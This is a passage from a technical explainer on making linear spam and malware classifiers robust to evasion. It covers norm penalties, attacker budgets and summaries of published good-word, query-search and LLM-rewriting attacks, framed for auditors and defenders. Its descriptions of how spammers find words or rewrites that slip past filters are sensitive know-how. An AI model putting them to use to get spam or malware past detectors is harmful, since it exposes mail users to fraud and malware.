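A builder who adds a norm penalty must choose which norm to penalise and how heavily. Most SVM software penalises the ℓ2 norm by default, but the matching penalty uses the dual of whichever norm measures the attacker's changes. Xu and colleagues conclude from their theorem that a close look at the disturbance in a particular application should guide the choice of penalty.

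A spammer who rewrites a few words has something like an ℓ1 budget. The matching penalty is the dual norm, ℓ∞, which is the largest absolute weight. An attacker who shifts every feature slightly has an ℓ∞ budget, and the matching penalty is ℓ1, the sum of the absolute weights. The ℓ2 penalty matches an ℓ2 attacker.

### Five filters trained on the same two messages

Suppose a filter is trained on one spam message with features (4, 3, 2, 0.5) and one legitimate message with the opposite values. The builder requires a margin of at least 1 on both and chooses the weights with the smallest penalty. The bias b is zero by symmetry. With the margin fixed at 1, each message lies at distance 1/‖w‖\* from the boundary, so the smallest dual norm gives the largest distance.

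An ℓ∞ penalty depends only on the largest weight. Raising the other weights to the same size increases the margin without increasing the penalty, so all four weights come out equal. An ℓ1 penalty increases by the same amount for a unit of weight on any feature, so all the weight goes on the first feature, where it adds most to the margin. The ℓ2 penalty makes the weights proportional to the feature values.

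The table also includes two mixed penalties. The elastic net combines ℓ1 with squared ℓ2, written here as (1−λ)‖w‖₁ + (λ/2)‖w‖₂² with λ = 20/21. The octagonal penalty, which Demontis, Russu and colleagues proposed, is (1−ρ)‖w‖₁ + ρ‖w‖∞, with ρ = 0.75 here. The weights are rescaled for readability, which doesn't change the distances.

| Penalty | Weights | Smallest ℓ1 evasion | Smallest ℓ2 evasion | Smallest ℓ∞ evasion | Evenness |
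|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 9.5 | 4.75 | 2.38 | 1 |
| Octagonal | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 9 | 5.20 | 3 | 0.75 |
| ℓ2 | (4, 3, 2, 0.5) | 7.31 | 5.41 | 3.08 | 0.59 |
| Elastic net | (3, 2, 1, 0) | 6.67 | 5.35 | 3.33 | 0.5 |
| ℓ1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.25 |

Each pure penalty does best against the attacker it matches. The five filters rank in opposite orders against the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attackers, so a builder who chooses the pure penalty that matches the wrong attacker gets the least robust of the five.

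The shapes of the norm balls explain the pattern. With two features, the pairs of weights with the same ℓ1 penalty form a diamond. Training in effect grows this diamond from the origin until it touches the line of weights that satisfy the margin requirement. It usually touches at a corner, and the corners lie on the axes, where one weight is zero. The ℓ∞ penalty gives a square, whose corners lie on the diagonals, where both weights have the same size. The penalty that fits an attacker has the opposite shape to the attacker's budget. An ℓ1 attacker moves inside a diamond and does the most damage at a corner, by changing a single feature. The square penalty defends against this by making no single feature especially influential.

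Dropping features can help even against an attacker who changes all of them. Suppose the attacker can move every feature by 2.5. A unit of weight on the fourth feature adds 0.5 to the spam message's score but lets the attacker subtract 2.5, so the filter is better off without it. The same is true of the third feature, which adds 2. The evenly weighted filter starts with a score of 9.5 and loses 10, so the spam gets through. The ℓ1 filter starts with 4 and loses only 2.5, so it still catches the spam.

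Research on neural networks mostly uses the ℓ∞ budget, which leads to sparse weights. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) describes ℓ∞ as the standard choice in adversarial training. Its regulariser, applied to a linear classifier, reduces to the ℓ1 norm plus a multiple of the ℓ2 norm, a combination known to produce sparse weights. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) notes that work on image attacks regularly defaults to ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ "without further investigation". A builder who copies the ℓ∞ budget into a spam filter tends to concentrate the weight on few words, which helps a spammer who edits few words.

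The units of the features also affect which attacker a penalty implies. Xu and colleagues observe that rescaling features to roughly equal variance amounts to assuming larger disturbances in some directions than in others. If a builder standardises the features and then penalises the weights, the implied attacker can change any feature by one standard deviation with equal ease. That may be reasonable for measurement noise, but a feature that varies a lot between messages isn't necessarily easy for a spammer to change.

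### Evenness and the octagonal compromise

The last column of the table is the weight evenness,

E = ‖w‖₁ / (d‖w‖∞),

where d is the number of features. It equals 1 when all weights have the same size and 1/d when a single feature carries everything. Multiplying E by d gives a rough count of the features that share the work. The ℓ2 filter has an evenness of 0.59, so its four features do the work of about 2.4 equally weighted ones.

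Evenness doesn't measure how well the features separate spam from legitimate mail. A filter with equal weights on 200 meaningless words has perfect evenness but detects no spam. The score divided by ‖w‖∞ still gives the exact ℓ1 distance. Evenness is at most a quick way to compare filters that detect spam about equally well.

Sparsity, the share of weights that are exactly zero, reduces the storage and computation a filter needs, but it usually makes the filter easier to evade because an attacker has only a few features to deal with. Demontis, Russu and colleagues designed the octagonal penalty to balance sparsity against resistance to evasion. With two features, its contour has eight corners, four on the axes and four on the diagonals, so training can set some weights to zero and make others equal.

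In the example, the octagonal penalty drops the weakest feature and gives the other three equal weights. Three weights of 1 give a score of 9 and a penalty of 1.5, or 6 points of score per unit of penalty. A fourth weight of 1 would add 0.5 to the score and 0.25 to the penalty, only 2 points per unit, so including it would lower the ratio. The third weight adds 2 points for the same 0.25, or 8 per unit, so including it raises the ratio. Dropping the fourth feature shortens the ℓ1 distance from 9.5 to 9 and lengthens the ℓ∞ distance from 2.38 to 3.

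### Spam words and PDF keywords

Demontis, Russu and colleagues compared the five penalties in an experiment first published in 2016. For spam, they used the TREC 2007 collection, a public set of labelled emails, and represented each message by which of 200 words it contained. For malware, they used PDF files and represented each file by how often each of 114 PDF keywords occurred. They drew 500 legitimate and 500 malicious samples, split them into training and test sets, and repeated the procedure five times.

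The attacker changed more and more features of the malicious test samples. At each step, the experiment measured the area under the ROC curve up to a false positive rate of 10%. The ROC curve plots the share of malicious samples caught against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The area summarises detection over a range of thresholds, but 10% is a lot of legitimate mail to block. With at most 500 legitimate samples in a test, the experiment couldn't measure a rate as low as the one in 2,500 that SpamAssassin's maintainers aim for.

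The ℓ1 model describes spam attacks fairly well, because adding or removing a word changes one feature by one unit. The theory therefore favours the top of the table. Demontis, Russu and colleagues report that the octagonal penalty can improve both security and sparsity in spam and malware detection, which supports the compromise.

On the PDF files, evenness was a misleading guide to security because it counts all weights, including those the attacker couldn't exploit. The attacker could only add keywords, and adding one with a positive weight makes a file look more malicious. Only keywords with negative weights help the attacker, so each added keyword can lower the score by at most the size of the most negative weight.

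Two filters with four keywords show how far this can reverse a ranking. Suppose both give a malicious file a score of 3.

| Weights | Evenness | Changes needed if the attacker can add and remove | Changes needed if the attacker can only add |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| (3, 1, −0.5, −0.5) | 0.42 | 1 | 6 |

The filter with less even weights is three times easier to evade when the attacker can remove keywords and twice as hard when the attacker can't. A filter with no negative weights would withstand any number of added keywords, but it couldn't use any keyword as evidence that a file is legitimate.

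This attacker also falls outside Xu and colleagues' theorem. They require the set of possible changes to a single example to be symmetric, meaning that the changes can raise any weighted sum by as much as they can lower it. Every norm ball centred on zero meets this condition, but a set that contains only additions doesn't. An auditor can still calculate the worst case directly from the negative weights.

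### Earlier ways of spreading the weight

Researchers were trying to spread weight over features before anyone matched penalties to attack norms. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, trained a classifier against an attacker who may delete up to K features from each example, where deleting a feature means setting it to zero. For a given w, the attacker deletes the K features that contribute most to the margin. If sᵢ is the sum of those contributions, the worst-case hinge loss is

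max(0, 1 − marginᵢ + sᵢ).

This has the same form as the loss under a per-example budget, with sᵢ in place of ε‖w‖\*, but the damage now depends on the message as well as the weights. In the four-feature example, one deletion takes the evenly weighted filter's score from 9.5 to 5.5 and the ℓ1 filter's from 4 to zero. Modeling only deletion leaves out half of what spammers do, since they add harmless words as well as remove words like "winner".

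Globerson and Roweis reduced training against feature deletions to a single quadratic program that standard software can solve, even though the attacker has many combinations of deletions to choose from. They let the attacker delete fractions of features, which does not change the worst case, and then replaced the attacker's maximisation with an equivalent minimisation. The program needs roughly one variable for each feature of each example, so a thousand messages with a thousand features require about a million variables, compared with about 2,000 for an ordinary SVM. At the time, the method was practical only up to about a million variables.

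Globerson and Roweis tested the deletion-trained filter on two spam collections. SpamBase has 4,601 emails and 57 features, and the other collection has 5,000 emails from one author's mailbox and 185 features. Each training set had only 50 emails. On SpamBase, the filter made fewer errors than the SVM even when no features had been deleted. They suggest that the SVM may have overfitted such a small sample or that the mail may have changed over time. On the personal mail, the deletion-trained filter did better than the SVM with up to 20 deleted features. With more deletions, both filters did no better than always guessing the more common class.

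The experiments gave the method an easier test than a spammer would. In a test on handwritten digits, Globerson and Roweis removed pixels at random and chose K on held-out images with the same number of missing pixels. When 50 random pixels were missing from images of fours and sevens, the best K was 25, because 25 worst-case deletions are far more harmful than 25 random ones. K therefore shouldn't be read as the number of features that the builder expects to lose. An operator who doesn't know how strong the next attack will be also can't tune K on held-out data that matches it.

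Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, took the simpler approach of reweighting features. If a word has a weight of 4 under an ordinary ℓ2 penalty and the builder halves its feature value, the word needs a weight of 8 to have the same effect, which quadruples its squared penalty. Retraining then moves some of the weight to other words. This method needs only standard software, but the scaling factors don't come from any stated attack budget.

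Another heuristic is to train many linear classifiers on random subsets of the examples and features and average their outputs. Because each output is a weighted sum, the average is also a linear classifier, whose weights are the averages of the individual ones. It takes no longer to run than any one of them. Some subsets leave out a feature that would otherwise dominate, so its average weight falls and the classifier depends more on other features.

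### Limiting each weight directly

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, compared averaging with a more direct method, which keeps the usual SVM objective but confines each weight to a fixed interval. They justify the limits by showing that if an attacker changes K binary features, the average drop in the score per change is at most the average magnitude of the K largest weights, which can't exceed ‖w‖∞. Limiting every weight controls this norm much as an ℓ∞ penalty does. It also lets the builder set different limits for features that are easier or harder to manipulate.

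Their test case was Drebin, a detector that runs a linear SVM on yes-or-no features of Android apps, such as requested permissions, calls to system functions and network addresses. The data contained 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps. In each of ten runs, they trained on 30,000 apps and used the 10,000 most informative features out of more than a million. The strongest attacker knew all the weights and changed features in order of absolute weight, largest first, adding absent features with negative weights and removing present ones with positive weights. The attacker could add features to the manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components, but could not remove any from it.

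At a false positive rate of 1%, the ordinary SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after two changes, while the bounded SVM's took fifteen to fall that far. Demontis, Melis and colleagues call this about a tenfold improvement, although the ratio is 7.5. The largest weight averaged 2.5 in the ordinary SVM and 0.5 in the bounded one. Two changes could therefore lower the ordinary SVM's score by at most about 5, and fifteen could lower the bounded SVM's score by at most about 7.5. The averaged classifier, built from 50 SVMs, had a largest weight of about 1.

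The bounded SVM's weight limits were chosen by cross-validation to maximize the detection rate without an attack plus 0.01 times the average detection rate under simulated changes. The selected limits allowed larger positive weights than negative ones, so the best attack on the bounded SVM mostly removed features, whereas the best attack on the ordinary SVM mostly added them. This is an advantage because a malware author can add an unused permission or code that never runs without affecting how the app works, while removing a function call may break it. Setting separate limits for positive and negative weights therefore helps against attacks that mainly add or mainly remove features, which spreading the weights evenly does not address.

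No training method, including one that evens out the weights, can stop an attacker who can make enough changes, because the features of a malicious app become nearly identical to those of a benign one and no classifier that uses those features can tell them apart. Demontis, Melis and colleagues also tried a bounded SVM that used only manifest features, which their attacker couldn't remove, but this SVM detected significantly less malware even without an attack. These experiments changed only lists of features, so they don't show whether an attacker can build a working app for every altered list.

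### What even weights cost

The four-feature example gives an idea of the cost in accuracy. Suppose that spam and legitimate messages are equally common and scatter around the two original messages, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 3 in every feature. The error rates without any attack are then:

| Penalty | Error rate |
|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 5.7% |
| Octagonal | 4.2% |
| ℓ2 | 3.6% |
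| Elastic net | 3.7% |
| ℓ1 | 9.1% |

The ℓ∞ filter gives a weak, noisy feature as much weight as a strong one, while the ℓ1 filter discards useful evidence. The ℓ2 penalty gives the lowest error rate because this noise is equally large in every direction.

In the Android experiment, making the weights somewhat more even did not reduce detection when there was no attack. The averaged classifier had the best detection rate, above 96% at a 1% false positive rate, and the ordinary and bounded SVMs were only slightly behind. This result may depend on having thousands of partly redundant features. A fraud detector with a dozen measurements could have much less redundant evidence to spread the weight over.

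Saving memory is a stronger reason to use sparse weights. Sculley and Cormack studied "mini" spam filters that use only 2 to 64 features instead of about a million. The best of them performed nearly as well as full filters, especially when the labels came from ordinary users and contained mistakes. At four bytes per weight, a million personal filters with about a million weights each would take about 4.2 terabytes, compared with about 256 megabytes for filters with 64 weights each. But a spammer who learns which features such a filter uses has at most 64 to manipulate. An operator could reduce this risk by running a shared filter with evenly spread weights after the personal ones.

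Evenly spread weights also make a classifier's decisions harder to explain. Drebin lists the features that contributed most to a decision, which helps an analyst check a warning. Among the features that the attack changed most often, the heaviest held 0.25% of the total weight in the ordinary SVM, and none held more than about 0.04% in the bounded SVM. When thousands of features contribute similar amounts, a short list of them leaves out most of what determined the decision.

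### Seeing a wrong choice in a test

Accuracy on unaltered messages won't reveal a mismatched penalty. In the example, the ℓ2 and elastic net filters have almost the same error rate, but the ℓ1 attacker needs 7.31 units to evade the first and 6.67 to evade the second. The builder has to run the attack and plot the detection rate against attack strength, with the false positive rate held fixed. If detection collapses after one or two features are changed, as it did for the ordinary SVM in the Android experiment, the classifier puts too much weight on too few features. The remedy is an ℓ∞ or octagonal penalty, or a limit on each weight.

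The opposite mistake is to use an evenly weighted filter when the attacker can shift every feature slightly. Such a filter may fail even if it holds up well against an attacker who changes features one at a time. Running both attacks shows which mistake was made. In the example, an attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 5 evades only the ℓ1-penalised filter, and one with an ℓ∞ budget of 2.5 evades only the ℓ∞-penalised filter.

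The simulated attacker should also make only changes that the real one can make. In the two-filter comparison, a PDF test that allows keyword removal would favour the even filter, although the other is twice as hard to evade by adding keywords.

Builders sometimes change the weight given to each kind of error along with the penalty. Russu, Demontis and colleagues (2016) report in *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks* that using a penalty suited to the attack and weighting false positives and false negatives differently can together drastically improve a linear classifier's security. Training with each change separately and comparing the results at the same false positive rate would show how much of the improvement comes from the penalty.

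## Measuring a spam filter under attack

A filter's weights give the smallest change that could evade it. They don't show how many changes a spammer would need in practice, because most spammers can't see the weights and can only guess which words help. An auditor can measure this by playing the spammer:

1. Set the threshold so that the filter blocks a fixed share of legitimate mail.
2. Choose what the simulated spammer knows, which could be nothing about the filter, its answers to test messages, or all the weights.
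3. Add the words this spammer would pick until half of the spam that the filter used to block gets through, and record how many it took.
4. Retrain the filter on the altered spam and reset the threshold to the same false positive rate.
5. Let the spammer search again against the retrained filter.

Step 3 counts only blocked spam because the rest already gets past the filter. Setting the cutoff at half of the blocked spam makes the result a median, so a few very blatant messages can't distort it.

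### The Hotmail test

In 2005, Lowd and Meek carried out the first four steps on Hotmail. They trained their naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters on 500,000 messages that users had labelled before May 2004, and tested them on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first eight days of that month. The filters used just under 290,000 features, which were all words that appeared at least ten times in subjects or bodies, plus various header properties.

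Both filters blocked 10% of legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek briefly tried 5% and found the filters easier to evade, which makes sense, since raising the threshold brings every spam message's score closer to it. An operator who blocks one legitimate message in 2,500, as SpamAssassin's maintainers aim to, should probably expect spammers to need fewer words than the counts below.

The simulated spammer could only add words. Without any feedback from the filter, random dictionary words backfired, because their average weight was positive in both filters. So much spam already contained random words that a random word had become a slight sign of spam. Common English words did help, but it took between 845 and 2,110 of them. The best approach was to pick words that are frequent in ordinary English and rare in a public spam archive. The number of words needed then depended heavily on where the ordinary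 English came from:

| Source of ordinary English | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters news | 112 | 735 |
| Written English | 133 | 305 |
| Spoken English | 159 | 256 |
| Usenet posts | 257 | 149 |

The lowest figures, 112 and 149, come from different lists, and a spammer with no feedback wouldn't know which list to use. Someone who wanted a single list for both filters would do best with spoken English, at 256 words in the worse case. All of these counts are estimates that Lowd and Meek calculated from the typical weight of the words on each list, without putting altered messages through the filters.

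A spammer with an account behind the filter can send test messages and see which ones arrive. The spammer can then find a message that the filter barely blocks, try adding words to it one at a time, and keep the words that get it through. A slower version of this search also compares the words with one another and keeps those that the filter weights most heavily toward legitimate mail.

| Spammer's method | Naive Bayes: words | Queries | Maximum entropy: words | Queries |
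|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Quick search | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Slow search | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The value of the slow search depends on how much mail it gets through. Lowd and Meek suggest that 100,000 queries would be reasonable for delivering 10 million messages, while even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. Against the maximum entropy filter, the quick search is the better choice because it needs 11 more words but only about a sixteenth of the queries. To stop the search by limiting test messages, an operator would have to catch the spammer within the first few thousand.

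### Why the more accurate filter was easier to evade

Which of the two filters is easier to evade depends on whether the spammer can query the filter. Without queries, the spammer needs fewer words to evade naive Bayes than maximum entropy. This is partly because the spammer chooses words by comparing how often they occur in ordinary text and in spam, which is close to how naive Bayes sets its weights. With queries, evading maximum entropy takes about a third as many words as evading naive Bayes, even though maximum entropy catches more ordinary spam. An auditor who tests only one of these cases could therefore recommend the wrong filter.

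The reversal occurs because maximum entropy has a small number of very large weights. On the common scale described earlier, the average negative weight was nearly the same for naive Bayes (−0.0243) and maximum entropy (−0.0229), but the most negative weight was almost five times as large in maximum entropy. A spammer who can send queries finds the words with these extreme weights, instead of the words of roughly average weight that guessing yields.

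The obvious remedy is to penalise large weights more heavily. Lowd and Meek trained a maximum entropy model with a Gaussian prior, which assumes that weights are probably close to zero. A prior with variance σ² adds an ℓ2 penalty, ‖w‖₂²/(2σ²), to the training loss. They cut the variance from 0.1 to 0.01, which raises the penalty's coefficient from 5 to 50.

Every attack then needed 60% to 100% more words. For the slow search, this meant about 14 to 18 words instead of 9, still far fewer than the 29 that naive Bayes required. The number of queries also rose, but at most tripled. Lowd and Meek expected that an even tighter prior would make the filter more robust but less accurate on ordinary mail.

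So a tenfold stronger penalty produced less than a twofold improvement. Lowd and Meek didn't try the ℓ∞ penalty, which matches a spammer who adds a few words. Demontis, Russu and colleagues later included it in their TREC 2007 test.

### What an attacker can learn from queries

An attacker can reuse a list of good words on any number of messages. A related problem is to get one particular message through with as few changes as possible. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) formally defines this problem. The attacker starts with one input that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and can submit any other input and see the decision. Each change carries a penalty. Under this definition, the filter is learnable if the attacker can always find the passing input with the lowest total penalty, using a number of queries at most polynomial in the number of features and the length of the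 numbers involved.

For continuous features, linear filters are learnable to within any factor above 1. The attacker changes one feature at a time until the decision flips, which reveals the weights up to a common scale. If the cost of a change is proportional to its size, the lowest-cost attack then changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. This is the same ℓ1 attack on the heaviest feature, except that the attacker must first find out which feature that is.

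The attacker doesn't need to learn the filter's weights. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) show in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* that if any point at a given ℓ1 distance from the original message passes a linear filter, then some corner of the ℓ1 ball of that radius passes too. The ball has only 2d corners in d dimensions, so the attacker can test them all to see whether a budget is large enough, then narrow down the smallest sufficient budget by binary search.

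This works for every classifier whose blocked region is convex, including linear ones, and the number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. Nelson and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee success on this wider family with fewer queries than there are features. If the attacker measures the size of a change in ℓ2 instead, the number of queries can grow exponentially.

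Both results assume that the filter stays fixed and that the attacker can submit any point in feature space. Yes-or-no features need a separate analysis. For these, Lowd and Meek prove that deciding whether a given word can ever affect the filter's decision is NP-complete, so no efficient general method for it is known. This at first seems to favour the filter.

It can be hard to tell whether a word ever changes a filter's decision. Suppose three words have weights 3, 5 and 8, a fourth has weight 0.5, and the filter blocks any message that totals more than 11. The fourth word matters only if some combination of the others adds up to exactly 11, as 3 and 8 do. With hundreds of words and arbitrary whole-number weights, finding such a combination is the subset-sum problem, a standard hard case.

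The proof gives an operator little protection, because a spammer doesn't need to know about every word. Lowd and Meek show that when every change counts equally, an attacker can efficiently find a message that passes the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The attacker starts with any message that passes and treats its differences from the desired spam as a list of changes. They then repeatedly undo one change, or replace two changes with one, whenever the result still passes. Suppose a passing version existed with fewer than half as many changes as the current one. Its most helpful change would have to help more than the two least helpful changes in the current version combined, so the attacker could still replace those two with it. The search therefore stops only when the number of changes is at most twice the minimum.

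On the Hotmail filters, the search did better than the guarantee. Lowd and Meek ran it 1,000 times for each filter and word list, always starting from one spam message and one legitimate message:

| Filter and available words | Median changes | Median cost relative to the minimum | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes, 1,000 common words | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 |
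| Maximum entropy, 23,000 dictionary words | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy, 1,000 common words | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 |

In the worst runs, the attack made 1.5 times the minimum number of changes. Restricting the search to 1,000 common words cut the number of queries by about 90% and required only two extra changes against the maximum entropy classifier.

These figures exclude the runs that could not start, which were 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy. In those runs, swapping words between the two message bodies never produced a pair that differed in one word and got different decisions. A real spammer could start again with another pair of messages, so these failures would probably delay an attack more than prevent it. Some cases were very hard, with one message needing 723 changes to get past naive Bayes and one search taking almost 6.5 million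 queries.

### Retraining and its limits

Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. They split their test mail in half and altered the spam in one half, adding up to 100 words from the spammer's list to each message and stopping as soon as the message got through. They then retrained the filters with many copies of this altered mail and attacked the spam in the other half.

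Before retraining, the words from the slow search made naive Bayes block 87% less spam and maximum entropy block 99.9% less. Retraining essentially restored both filters. Naive Bayes then blocked 1.4% more of the attacked spam than the original filter had blocked without an attack, and maximum entropy blocked 0.15% less. Neither filter got worse on unaltered mail.

This is a very good result, but for an easy version of the problem. Lowd and Meek chose the number of copies that gave the best performance on test data, which somewhat overstates how well the retrained filters work. More importantly, they reported no new search against the retrained filters, so the procedure stopped before step 5. After retraining, a filter no longer treats the words on the old list as signs of legitimate mail. A spammer with a test account can look for a new list, so the outcome depends on whether the spammer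 or the operator is faster, and Lowd and Meek say they assume, and hope, that the operator is.

Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, found the same benefit and weakness. Adding 10 good words to half of the training spam raised logistic regression's detection rate under their heaviest attack by 32%. When they added 30 words, good words started to make a message more likely to be caught. They point out that retraining only works while the spammer keeps using the words the filter was retrained on.

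In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu made 1,000 versions of one short spam message, each with 100 common English words added. SpamBayes, a filter based on word statistics, passed 943 of them as legitimate, and still passed 735 after training on the original message without the added words. Another filter, CRM114, passed none, even with 400 added words. They used only one spam message, but the results suggest that the number of added words needed to evade one filter may not apply to another.

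### Judging parts of a message separately

A linear filter adds the scores of all the words in a message into one total, so harmless words can cancel out suspicious ones. Jorgensen and colleagues tried to prevent this with multiple-instance learning. Their filter splits each message into parts, scores the parts separately, and treats the message as spam if any part looks like spam. The most successful version sorted the words into likely spam, neutral and likely legitimate groups. Good words that a spammer adds mostly end up in the third group, where they can't offset the suspicious words in the first.

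They tested this on 36,674 messages from the public TREC 2006 collection, training on each batch of about 3,300 messages and testing on the next batch in time. The attack added up to 500 good words to half of the spam. Detection rates fell as follows:

| Filter | No attack | 500 words added to half the spam |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-instance, words sorted by type | 96.3% | 92.7% |
| Multiple-instance, message cut in the middle | 97.2% | 67.3% |
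| Logistic regression | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Linear-filter baseline: SVM | 98.4% | 53.1% |
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% |

The last column understates the damage because half of the spam was never altered. Assuming each filter still caught the unaltered half at its original rate, logistic regression caught about 15% of the attacked messages and naive Bayes about 2%, compared with 89% for the best multiple-instance filter.

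Jorgensen and colleagues, however, measured the drop in spam caught at a fixed precision of 90%, which made it larger than it would have been at a fixed false positive rate. At that precision, one in ten flagged messages is legitimate. When an attack halves the spam that a filter catches, the filter has to flag half as many legitimate messages to keep the same precision. This requires a higher threshold, which lets more spam through.

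The multiple-instance defence loses some accuracy on ordinary mail, but it avoids a larger loss because it still learns from legitimate-looking words and only limits how much they can offset evidence of spam. Jorgensen and colleagues also trained logistic regression on spam-indicating words only, which gives the filter without negative weights described in the previous section. Added words had no effect on this filter, but it never caught more than 72.3% of spam.

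Better-informed attackers did more damage. Cutting messages in the middle works only if the spammer puts the good words at one end. When the spammer scattered them through the text, detection with this method fell from 67.3% to 50.6%. In the most extreme test, the spammer knew the training set and every feature, and added all the useful good words to every spam message. The best multiple-instance filter still caught 74.3% of the spam, while logistic regression caught 5.7%. But precision also fell, and Jorgensen and colleagues considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes.

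A filter can seem resistant to added words because it doesn't read them. One filter based on data compression seemed fairly resistant, but by default it read only the first 2,500 bytes of a message, and the attack put its words at the end. When the researchers let it read 10,000 bytes, its detection rate under attack dropped to 62.7%.

### Current filters and text rewritten by language models

Researchers still build linear text filters. *Context-Aware Phishing Email Detection Using Machine Learning and NLP* (2026) compares naive Bayes with logistic regression on more than 53,000 emails, using word frequencies as features. But attacks have become more varied. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) attack six neural filters by changing characters, words and sentences, and test the filters on whole paragraphs written by AI.

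The effect of a change depends on the filter. Hotoğlu and colleagues describe an earlier attack that reduced a neural filter's accuracy on the Enron mail collection from 99% to 40% by altering individual characters. They also describe a study by Ozkan and colleagues of naive Bayes and SVM filters, in which disguising words had little effect but adding or replacing words did serious damage.

*SpaLLM-Guard* (2025) tests language models as SMS spam filters, both as supplied and after further training on spam, and finds one of them vulnerable to invisible characters. A word count is a poor measure of this attack, since an invisible character may change the filter's input without changing what the reader sees.

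A filter can undo some character tricks before it computes its features. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) adds spelling correction and word splitting for this purpose. Neither step has much to correct in a message that a language model has rewritten in clean English. Such rewording lowered detection for every model tested in *Phishing Detection in the Gen-AI Era* (2025). Traditional classifiers lost significant accuracy, and detectors based on language models lost less.

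The most informative comparison comes from *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey with its own benchmark of ten phishing detectors. The researchers rewrote the same 1,600 phishing messages using three methods, so differences between the results can't come from the original messages. One method mainly replaced words with synonyms, one followed fixed rules, and one let a language model rewrite fairly freely while keeping names and other details consistent. The table gives five detectors' results on the synonym and language-model methods. Results are Matthews correlation coefficients, which account for both false positives and false negatives and are 1 for perfect classification and 0 for chance.

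| Detector | Synonym replacement | Free rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| SecureNet | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| PhishingV3 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| ScamLLM | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Rspamd | 0.09 | 0.13 |

Free rewriting was much harder for the three detectors that had done best on synonyms, but SpamAssassin did better on it. Results also depended on which language model wrote the phishing messages. With the same prompts, SpamAssassin's coefficient ranged from 0.10 for Llama to 0.36 for Claude, and Rspamd's was zero for GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude. SecureNet caught 7.4% of the phishing written by DeepSeek, while a detector built on XGBoost, a decision-tree method, caught 87.8%.

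These numbers don't show how the filters would rank as operators run them. Chen and colleagues used each detector as released, without setting them all to the same false positive rate, so a low coefficient could mean missed phishing, blocked legitimate mail or a badly placed threshold. They also concentrated on message text, whereas a working SpamAssassin installation can use network tests too.

Nine of the ten detectors did worse on text from language models than on human-written text, but this does not show that text from language models is always harder to catch. The two kinds came from different datasets, and Chen and colleagues do not attribute the whole gap to the models. The results from the 1,600 shared messages are stronger evidence, and they show that robustness to one kind of rewriting is little evidence of robustness to another.

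### Whether a word count still describes the attack

A budget of changed words fits synonym replacement reasonably well. Each replacement removes one word and adds another, so ten replacements change up to 20 yes-or-no features. The score changes by the combined effect of those features' weights, and the auditor can calculate the worst case the same way as for added words.

A limit on the number of changed words is a poor fit for free rewriting. Rewriting a message of 100 different words could change close to 200 features. If the auditor lets the attacker make any 200 changes, almost any filter will fail in the worst case, since nine well-chosen words were enough to get the typical message past the maximum entropy filter. But a language model asked for a more polite email doesn't choose words by their weights. Many of its changes will cancel out, and some will raise the spam score. The number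 of changed words is also a poor measure of effort, because the spammer types much the same instruction whether the model changes ten words or a hundred.

Another limitation of the good-word test is that its spammer only adds words, whereas a language model rewriting a message can also remove suspicious ones. Chen and colleagues compared the freely rewritten phishing messages that SecureNet and PhishingV3 missed with those they caught. References to logins or accounts were 36 to 38 percentage points less common in the missed messages, and explicit requests for information were 31 to 39 points less common. These are correlations, but they suggest that a filter can fail because the evidence it usually relies on is missing, even when no good words have been added.

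Language models also make the older good-word attack harder to detect. A defender could look for lists of unrelated words, but Lowd and Meek noted in 2005 that a spammer could use a language model to turn such a list into sentences. That is far easier now, so it's still worth counting the added words needed to evade a filter that relies on word weights.

For rewritten mail, a more natural budget is the number of versions a spammer can test. If a filter detects 90% of rewrites, a spammer who can try 20 versions of a message has about an 88% chance that at least one will pass, assuming the versions succeed or fail independently. They probably won't be fully independent, because versions of the same message share a purpose and often a link. An auditor can measure the effect by generating many rewrites of each blocked message, with several models and instructions, and plotting the share of messages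 with at least one passing version against the number of versions tried. The false positive rate should stay fixed throughout, as in the Hotmail test.

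## Replacing a uniform budget with a cost for each feature

A spammer who has to delete the product's name from an advertisement loses more than one who has to delete an exclamation mark, but a count of changed words treats the two edits as equal. Telling them apart takes a cost function, a rule that gives the attacker's expense for turning one input into another, feature by feature. Lowd and Meek used the simplest kind in their 2005 work on query attacks. They start from the message that makes the best sales pitch and give each feature i a price aᵢ per unit, so that a change δ costs

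a₁|δ₁| + a₂|δ₂| + … .

If every feature costs 1 per unit of change, the total cost is the ℓ1 norm of the change. Costs need not be monetary. Lowd and Meek point out that a card fraudster who skips certain purchases may be less likely to be detected but also gets less from the fraud.

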